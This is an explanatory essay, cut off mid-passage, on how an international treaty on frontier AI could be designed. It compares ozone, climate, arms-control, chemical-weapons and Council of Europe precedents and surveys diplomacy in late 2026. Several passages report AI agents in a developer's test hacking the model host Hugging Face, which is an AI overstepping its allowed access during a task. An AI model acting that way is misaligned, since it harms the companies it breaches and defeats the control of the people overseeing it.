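# Designing an international treaty on advanced AI: principles, technical annexes and enforcement

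## What a treaty can do, and why AI makes the design hard

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates duties under international law. States have used treaties to regulate aircraft, merchant ships, nuclear material, toxic chemicals and the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists, campaign groups and some governments now want similar international rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The drafters of such a treaty must decide what form it takes, which rules to fix and which to allow to change, how to check compliance, what happens after a breach, and how states join and leave.

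### How a treaty binds states and reaches companies

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, however many others join. A government negotiates and signs a text and later ratifies it, usually after getting the approval its constitution requires. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Ratification makes the state a party. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the general rules, requires parties to carry out their treaties in good faith and bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for breaking them.

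Treaties of this kind normally bind companies only indirectly, through each state's own law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), for example, requires every party to prohibit people and firms on its territory from doing what the Convention forbids to states, to back the prohibition with criminal law, and to apply that law to its own nationals abroad. Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, and the United States, which ratified the Convention in 1997, passed its implementing act in 1998. An American firm that makes a forbidden chemical breaks American law and faces American prosecutors, while the American government is responsible to the other parties for passing and applying that law.

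An AI treaty would have to work the same way. A party that hosts a developer would need a statute obliging the developer to, for example, report large training runs or admit inspectors. The treaty's effect would then depend heavily on whether the authorities enforce that statute against a firm their own government may regard as a national asset. If the developer is in a state that has not joined, the parties can reach it only indirectly, for example through their own markets. Domestic law can also come before any treaty, and some officials think it may be enough. The European Union already has its AI Act, and CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

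Amending a treaty takes most of the work of making one, because states have to negotiate the new wording and then ratify it one by one. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The following May the parties to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, agreed on a new article against the use of weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Hardly any state would defend such attacks, yet the article needed 102 ratifications and came into force only in October 1998, more than fourteen years later. Even then it bound only the states that had ratified it, which is the general rule for amendments unless a treaty provides otherwise. As a result, two versions of the same treaty may apply to different parties for a time.

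### The working parts of a treaty

Drafters deal with this slowness by splitting a treaty into layers. The main text holds the numbered articles, which normally change only by formal amendment. A technical annex holds detailed rules, lists or numbers. It may or may not be binding, and it often changes by a quicker procedure. A protocol is a separate agreement that adds specific duties to an existing treaty. It needs its own ratification, so a state can accept the treaty and decline the protocol. Most technical treaties also create treaty bodies, such as an assembly of all parties, a smaller elected council or a permanent secretariat, to manage the treaty's work between major conferences.

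Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties comply. Enforcement means the consequences that follow a finding of non-compliance. A treaty can have either without the other, though people often confuse them. For example, it can have excellent inspectors but no penalties, or set stiff penalties without giving anyone the right to establish the facts.

All of these layers except a protocol govern a flight from Nairobi to Singapore. The main text of the Chicago Convention recognises each state's sovereignty over its airspace. The annexes cover subjects such as pilots' licences and runway markings, and the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency the Convention created, updates them. The agency's auditors check whether Kenya and Singapore supervise their airlines and airports properly. If an airline defies a final ruling against it, the parties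 must close their airspace to that airline.

### Three features of AI that strain the design

AI models are harder to observe and count than aircraft, so many proposals for regulating them start from the training process that produces them. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly during training while processing a very large body of text or other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual kind of language model requires roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

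Training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, is a practical measure for a treaty to use. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and very large totals require thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in a data centre that somebody has to build and power. But it is only a proxy for what the finished model can do, since better methods get more capability out of the same amount of compute. A compute threshold, the amount above which a rule applies, would therefore need revision from time to time.

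An AI treaty will need revision because the technology changes within months, which is the feature of AI least suited to treaty-making. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, a journalist's account, says that language models struggled to form a sentence ten years ago and that AI systems have made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics in recent months. The aviation amendment took fourteen years, which is longer than that whole period. If the articles of an AI treaty name a particular test or hazard, it may be out of date before enough states have ratified the treaty. The obvious remedy is to put the detail in annexes that a treaty body can change quickly, but a state that ratifies such a treaty commits itself to rules that nobody has yet written, which legislatures tend to dislike.

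Frontier AI development is also concentrated in a small group of companies, and BetaKit describes the United States and China as the two nations leading the race. This makes a treaty easier in one respect, since a handful of governments and firms would cover most frontier development. But either leading state can make the treaty ineffective by staying out, and the state that is ahead has the least reason to accept limits. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to the Russian technology site CNews, in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Countries far from the frontier worry that controls written in the name of safety will permanently lock them out of the technology.

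The remaining difficulty is that a trained model is a file, which can be copied. Anyone who obtains it, by theft or because the developer published it, can duplicate it at almost no cost and run it on suitable hardware in another country. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material by comparing a plant's records with its stores, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so a similar check would find nothing missing. Copies are also nearly impossible to recall. Controls on AI therefore have to apply early, to chips, data centres and training, or else to the security of the finished file. If inspectors need close access to a model, they create another place from which it could leak, and this gives developers and their governments a credible reason to refuse them.

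### Where governments stood in late 2026

No binding global treaty on frontier AI exists. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Between September and late November 2026, governments issued declarations, set up a bilateral dialogue and held a divided vote at the UN, but none of these steps opened negotiations on a frontier AI treaty.

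Much of the urgency came from events that summer, when AI agents in a test run by the American developer OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement in response to this and similar failures. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

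That last request comes closest to a treaty body, though "explore" is a cautious verb. The statement is not binding, and *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that it sets no thresholds and creates no agency. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Spain and the presidents of South Africa and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent.

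The next day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. CNews reported that at the Security Council that week, the American representative spoke against global governance of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation on safety. China has not yet had to respond to a draft treaty with inspection clauses, so it is hard to know how much weight to give its stated wish for rules.

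The US government preferred promises from companies. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety measures, which CNA noted has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an open letter that voluntary commitments are not enough. They proposed an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures.

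France took up the subject on 9 November with Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). This declaration from President Macron's office commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. BetaKit counted six countries backing it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had already signed the September statement. BetaKit also counted ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counted seven. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not join.

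The companies in Paris agreed to allow some independent testing, to give early warning of trouble and to shut systems down when things go wrong. These are fairly concrete duties of the sort a technical annex might contain. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French communiqué, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power.

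*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two new UN institutions, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting both by 79 votes to 57. Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported 47, along with objections from the United States and the European Union. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The debate was largely about the sponsors' call for wider access to AI for developing countries and their opposition to its monopolisation by a few states and companies. The draft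 leaves out military uses and was due before the full Assembly in December. Even if the Assembly adopts it, the resolution will not bind states as a treaty would.

Autonomous weapons are a separate matter, and a group of government experts has been discussing a legally binding instrument on them. 72news.ru, citing another Russian outlet, reported that states had put off the question of regulation until 2028.

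The United States and China are the two governments whose consent matters most. After a summit in Washington in late September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except for the name of the technology. Washington wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and Beijing wrote "AI". The difference matters because a treaty needs one agreed definition of what it regulates. The channel has a similar problem. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

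Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called in general terms for AI to remain under human control. Without an agreed text, there is nothing to ratify and no wording to check conduct against.

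Competition over hardware continued regardless. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing objected. Bessent expected the two leaders to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

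## Choosing between a framework, a detailed treaty and a separate agency

Drafters first have to decide what kind of treaty to write. Governments can agree on general aims now and leave specific duties to later protocols, put every duty into one detailed treaty, or keep the treaty short and give the technical work to a separate agency.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds states. Precision is how exactly its rules describe the conduct they require. Delegation is how much authority states give to a third body, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make new rules. An agreement can score high on one dimension and low on another. The paper classes the 1985 ozone convention as binding but vague. It puts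 the Montreal Protocol that followed in the same class as the American–Soviet arms control treaties, which were binding and precise but delegated little. Public argument about AI rules is mostly about whether they should be voluntary, which is a question of obligation, but a treaty's drafters also have to decide how precise the rules should be and how much authority to delegate.

### The framework route in ozone and climate

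A framework convention sets aims, general duties and institutions, and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of the model for the Institute for Law & AI, find that such a convention normally has at least three types of clause. The first states the objectives of the whole regime. The second creates broad commitments, for example to take "measures" or develop policies, which are vague but bind the parties from the start. The third sets up the bodies that keep negotiations going, usually a secretariat and a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all the member states. In most cases, only parties to the convention can join its protocols.

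The ozone treaties are the best argument for this model. In March 1985, states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, about ten years after chemists first warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The convention obliged parties to take "appropriate measures" against harmful activities, cooperate in research and exchange data, but it did not limit any chemicals. Some governments had wanted a protocol on CFCs at the same time, but the American and European camps could not agree on what it should restrict. The conference therefore passed a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to restart the talks and aim for a protocol in 1987.

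Two months later, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and required cuts reaching 50 per cent by the end of the 1990s. It also froze consumption of three halons, chemicals common in fire extinguishers. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, just over three months after the convention. Parties have since tightened the controls repeatedly, partly through adjustments, which bind every party without ratification.

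The climate treaties began in much the same way but progressed far more slowly. States adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. Under the convention, industrialised countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, but the wording was too loose to enforce. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 added binding national targets for those countries, totalling a cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. It could enter into force only once the ratifying states included industrialised countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, which accounted for more than a third of those emissions, declined to ratify, so the protocol did not take effect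 until February 2005, after Russia had ratified it.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped negotiated targets and let each party set its own. Parties are legally required to submit a target and update it, but not to achieve it. In Abbott's terms, they accepted weaker obligation in return for wider participation. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* credits this change with the agreement's membership of more than 190 parties, but also blames it for weak pledges and free-riding. The agreement entered into force in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption.

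According to Villalobos and Maas, the Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. The two main protocols to the 1992 biodiversity convention took ten and twenty-one years. On these figures the ozone agreements look like the exception, and a drafter should ask why.

The difference between ozone and climate is partly economic. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes on the market in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. Fossil fuels, by contrast, are used throughout the economy. American politics also differed. The US government pushed for controls on CFCs, but in July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate protocol that left out developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

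The resolution with its target date probably helped too, but a date alone does not explain the speed. The climate negotiators also set a deadline, in Berlin in 1995, and met it in Kyoto, but ratification was then slow.

Few companies and countries produce frontier AI, as was the case with ozone-depleting chemicals. But restraint would be harder, as it is with climate change, because no developer has a harmless substitute for a frontier model ready to sell and the leading state is again reluctant. The ozone timetable is therefore not a safe basis for planning an AI treaty.

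### A detailed treaty and a treaty with an agency

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, is a good example of a detailed treaty. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and to 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules. Its protocols and annexes ran to hundreds of pages of definitions, data, notification duties and procedures for twelve types of on-site inspection. The two governments carried out inspections themselves and handled disputes through a joint commission.

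Negotiating START took nine years, on and off. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signature, so a further protocol made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties in its place. The treaty entered into force in December 1994, the parties had made the required cuts by the end of 2001, and it expired in 2009.

A detailed treaty between the United States and China could borrow a good deal from START, and the two could negotiate it without a conference of 190 states. But START limited missiles and bombers, which changed slowly and which both sides already knew how to count. An AI treaty that took nine years to negotiate, as START did, would regulate systems that were already obsolete.

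The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 instead relies on a separate agency for verification. It has only eleven articles, and no inspectors or secretariat of its own. The states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article III requires them to accept safeguards under separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States had founded the IAEA in 1957 under its own statute, to promote civil nuclear energy and guard against its military use, so it had been operating for more than ten years when the treaty gave it this larger task. Membership is also separate, and India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the agency but have never joined the treaty.

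A short AI treaty on this pattern would need an agency to rely on, and none exists. Several governments have national AI safety institutes that test models, but these have no right to enter another country's data centres. The scientists' letter of October 2026 called for an international oversight body, which would in effect mean creating the agency before the treaty. The IAEA also came before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and its statute entered into force in July 1957, with both superpowers as members.

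The table rates these agreements roughly on the three dimensions.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | High | High | Low: the parties decide together |
| Climate convention (1992) | High in form | Low | Low |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | High for industrialised countries | High | Moderate: a committee rules on compliance |
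| Paris Agreement (2015) | High for submitting targets, none for meeting them | Moderate | Low: experts review reports |
| START (1991) | High | Very high | Very low |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | High | Moderate | High: IAEA inspectors |

### The Council of Europe's convention

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024 after roughly two years of negotiation. States outside Europe took part, but China did not. Wade Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from the Berlin think tank GPPi, finds that the United States and the European Commission dominated the discussions.

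The Council of Europe's convention requires each party to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights and does not undermine democratic institutions. Parties must implement principles such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy, and must offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system violates. They must also assess and reduce risks, and consider whether to ban some uses. These obligations are binding, but very few are precise enough for anyone to show a clear breach. Its *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

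The Council of Europe convention has no technical annexes. It contains no compute threshold, list of tests or definition of a dangerous capability, so a treaty body has no technical content to update. An early draft included the possibility of further instruments, binding or not, to supplement the convention for particular sectors. The Council of Europe has since published a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems, but as non-binding guidance.

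The Council of Europe convention's most instructive compromise is its treatment of companies. Article 3 applies the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's purpose, and must declare how it will do so. A party can either apply the convention's obligations to companies or take other appropriate measures (European Commission, 2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has signed without a declaration but could still make one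 when it ratifies.

The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) was unhappy with this, as it had always held that a binding instrument should cover private actors. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*, PACE called on member states to recognise the convention's full applicability to private actors when they ratify it.

The convention largely excludes security. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption is a problem for frontier AI because much of the danger can arise before release. The agents that hacked Hugging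 Face in the summer of 2026 were being tested, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption would have covered that test.

A conference of the parties will discuss how to interpret and apply the convention, consider amendments and help settle disputes. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention does not provide for international inspectors or penalties.

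But the conference cannot meet until the convention is in force, and in late October 2026 it was not. The Council of Europe's published rule requires five ratifications, at least three of them by its member states, and then a wait of at least three months. The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU had ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as dnoticias.pt's *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial* reported. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, and none of its 27 countries has signed in its own name. The three member-state ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the fifteen non-EU members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Britain and Ukraine. Even if enough of them ratified in December 2026, the convention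 could not take effect before April 2027.

A single ratification in two years is a weak result for a treaty that requires so little, even though the ozone convention took three and a half years to enter into force. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports an explanation from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it mostly signals support for AI rules based on human rights. Governments get the reputational benefit when they sign, while ratification takes parliamentary time and exposes them to a conference that may develop firmer expectations. Signing does have some legal effect, because the law of treaties requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose.

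Hoxtell judges that the convention's compromises made it easier for states to accept and easier to apply to later technology, but that the exemptions for companies and national security will probably weaken its effect. In a treaty on frontier AI, those exemptions would exclude most of what the treaty was meant to regulate.

### Two designs for a broader framework

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, sets out a framework convention with protocols. The convention would contain an objective, a set of principles and a conference of the parties, and would leave most other institutions to the protocols so that states could agree quickly. The paper lists nine possible subjects for protocols, from access to AI in poorer countries to military use, and each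 protocol could proceed at its own speed.

A protocol on global public safety would have early priority. It would sort AI systems into four tiers according to the risk they pose to the world as a whole:

- **Negligible risk:** no common rules, though each country may still regulate.
- **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards. Conditions might include outside safety evaluations and protection of the model against theft.
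- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may develop the system until adequate controls exist.

The protocol would also create five institutions. A council of governments would decide how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission would estimate how much risk each type of system poses. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance, the joint laboratory would do the restricted research, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. Although the parent convention would delegate almost nothing, its first protocol would delegate more than any agreement in the table above.

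It is sensible to separate the political question of how much risk to accept from the scientific question of how large the risk is. Governments already answer the political question for nuclear plants, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. But nuclear engineers have accepted methods for estimating that chance, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that the equivalent methods for AI are at an early stage. They propose that where scientists disagree, regulators should use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. That would give great power to whoever decides which estimates are reasonable, because experts as far apart as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun might well place the same model in different tiers.

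The CIGI proposal would let a core group of states adopt the safety protocol first, with universal application as the eventual goal. This avoids waiting for every state, but a core group without the United States and China would have little frontier development to license.

Villalobos and Maas also prefer a framework, but they distrust one that leaves all the substance for later. They argue for a wide scope partly to avoid fragmentation. Without a common treaty, they expect that the United States and its allies might write rules that emphasize model safety and only lightly limit their own companies, while China might lead developing countries towards a separate set with strong duties to share the benefits of AI. A framework could include both concerns in general terms and keep the two groups in the same negotiations.

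They also argue that a detailed treaty written in a hurry could leave poor rules in place for decades, whereas protocols can wait until governments understand the technology better.

They also take seriously the objection that frameworks stall at principles. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whose work they draw on, argues that the need for a framework is a sign of political stalemate, so negotiations on any protocol with real duties will be long and difficult. Some states will ratify the vague framework and then refuse the protocols. Others will treat its minimum duties as the most anyone can expect of them. The treaty can also give the impression that somebody is dealing with the problem.

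They propose a hybrid, with general commitments across the whole subject and specific duties wherever states already agree. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste works roughly this way. It regulates shipments of waste in detail but left liability to a later protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, and twenty years later it still lacked the ratifications to enter into force. The case supports the hybrid because the detailed rules worked before liability was settled, but it also shows that the parts left for later can stall.

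For AI, Villalobos and Maas would put some outright prohibitions in the parent convention and have an international institution verify compliance from the start. If states would not accept full verification, Villalobos and Maas would include a basic system that the conference could develop without a new protocol. They would also list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to some markets or AI-related benefits conditional on compliance. The CIGI design differs mainly in keeping the parent convention light so that states can sign it soon.

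The hybrid depends on how much states agree on. Villalobos and Maas rely largely on 2024 UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and on a growing view that some systems should be off limits. The divided UN committee vote of November 2026 suggests that this agreement is limited. Villalobos and Maas propose prohibiting, among other things, highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning, yet the CIGI paper describes increasing efforts to build agents that plan and pursue goals with limited oversight. A state whose companies build such agents would not regard that prohibition as agreed.

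Reporting serious incidents looks more promising. The leaders' statement of September 2026, the scientists' letter and the American–Chinese communication channel all include some version of it. If states were considering a hybrid now, reporting incidents might be its first specific duty.

### The case for voluntary commitments first

Some would start with voluntary commitments instead of a treaty. Governments can make these without a vote in parliament and revise them within months, and companies can sign them directly, as some did in Paris. On this view, states should make rules law only after finding out which ones work. Harvard International Review, a student-run magazine, reports that most experts who compare AI with climate would rather have a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than a treaty, but it doesn't say how many experts it counted. States could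 also have both, as they do for climate, where the panel dates from 1988 and the convention from four years later.

The long record of voluntary AI rules can support either side. GPPi cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, the vast majority of them non-binding. Governments have experimented for years but have not yet produced common, verifiable rules for frontier developers.

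Nuclear accidents are a better test of the argument. In January 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on what states should report after a radioactive release that might cross borders. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitoring stations had detected the fallout. The guidelines had not changed its behaviour, but they gave negotiators a text to work from. States adopted a binding convention on early notification that September, and it entered into force in October.

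## Deciding what to fix in the main text and what to leave to annexes

Treaty drafters have to decide whether each rule belongs in the main text or an annex. Putting a rule in the main text protects it from hasty change, but can also make it almost impossible to correct once it is outdated. Article VIII of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) is an extreme case. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body. The same combination of states must then ratify it. Nobody has ever amended the treaty, so Article V still promises states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use these explosions to dig canals and harbours, but governments gave up the idea long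 ago.

### A test for each provision

A provision belongs in the main text if it states the bargain between the parties, will last for decades, and matters enough that some states would have refused to join had it been different. A rule for measuring compliance belongs in an annex or lower if it will be obsolete in two years and no government would have stayed out of the treaty over it.

In the nuclear case, the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons is the bargain. The deadline for reporting changes in a country's stock of nuclear material, 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened, is a measuring rule. It is hard to imagine a state refusing to join because the deadline was 30 days rather than 45.

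Some numbers that look technical are part of the political bargain. Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty determines which members may keep nuclear weapons by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. The scope of the ban was just as sensitive. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that the treaty bans explosive uses of nuclear material but not other military uses, because several states wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships.

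Some provisions are vital to the parties but go out of date quickly, and a compute threshold for AI may well be one of them. Drafters can split such a provision, putting its purpose and limits in the main text and the current figure in an annex. The procedure for changing the annex also belongs in the main text, because it determines how much future change a state accepts in advance.

### Chemical weapons: a ban by purpose, with lists for inspectors

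The Chemical Weapons Convention makes this division very clearly. Its main text bans chemicals by purpose. Under Article II, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes. Every such chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for one of four permitted purposes:

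- peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

The types and quantities must also fit the stated purpose, which makes that purpose easier to judge. A laboratory that tests gas masks could plausibly need a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes. Lawyers call the whole rule the general purpose criterion.

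OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists chemicals in three schedules and gives criteria for each. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that pose a similarly high risk, and that have little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but are not made in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes. Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in bulk for such purposes. The schedules determine what states declare and what inspectors look at, with the tightest rules for Schedule 1. According to the annex, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

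Chlorine is on none of the three lists. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, puts world production at more than 55 million tonnes a year, far too much for any inspection scheme to follow. It adds that no negotiator in the late 1980s and early 1990s expected anyone to choose chlorine as a weapon again. They were wrong, but the mistake did little harm to the ban, because anyone who releases chlorine to hurt people is still using a chemical weapon. The OPCW could therefore investigate its suspected use at Douma in Syria in April 2018.

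The design was tested again in March 2018, when someone used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, to try to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. No schedule listed Novichoks at the time. The parties added them to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first additions since the Convention took effect in 1997, according to Chemistry World. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms that such changes need no ratification. The listing took effect on 7 June 2020 and, according to the academic website Costanzi Research, brought the agents under the Convention's declaration and verification rules. If the ban had covered only listed chemicals, Novichoks would have been legal for 27 months after the attack.

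The separation is less complete in practice than on paper. The Trench observes that Russia tends to stress the schedules over the general purpose criterion. Russia also objected at first to listing Novichoks, and dropped its objection after other states accepted its own proposal to add more chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. A state that treats the list as the definition has a reason to keep chemicals off it. Parts of Article II also depend on the schedules. For instance, a riot control agent must be a chemical that no schedule lists, so scheduling one would remove it from that category.

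A purpose-based ban also needs provisions for detecting violations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar purpose rule but no schedules, inspectors or formal verification procedure. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for AI governance, recounts that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The ban was broad enough to cover the whole programme, but the treaty provided no means of detecting it.

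The chemical rules also have a rough counterpart to a compute threshold. Countries must declare any plant that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals. The threshold is 30 tonnes for any one of these chemicals that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in nerve agents and mustard gas. The declarations show inspectors where the relevant equipment and skills are. They don't imply wrongdoing, and most such plants make ordinary products.

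### The nuclear ladder of documents

The nuclear rules have more layers than the chemical ones. The top layer is Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires each state without nuclear weapons to make its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. This separate consent is legally necessary because, as Rockwood notes, a state does not accept safeguards merely by joining the agency.

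The next step down is a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). The IAEA's Board asked the director general to use it as the basis for negotiations, so that states would get broadly the same terms. The first part contains the basic undertakings and the second contains the procedures. The state and the agency must both consent to any amendment of their agreement, but they may arrange a simplified procedure for amending the second part.

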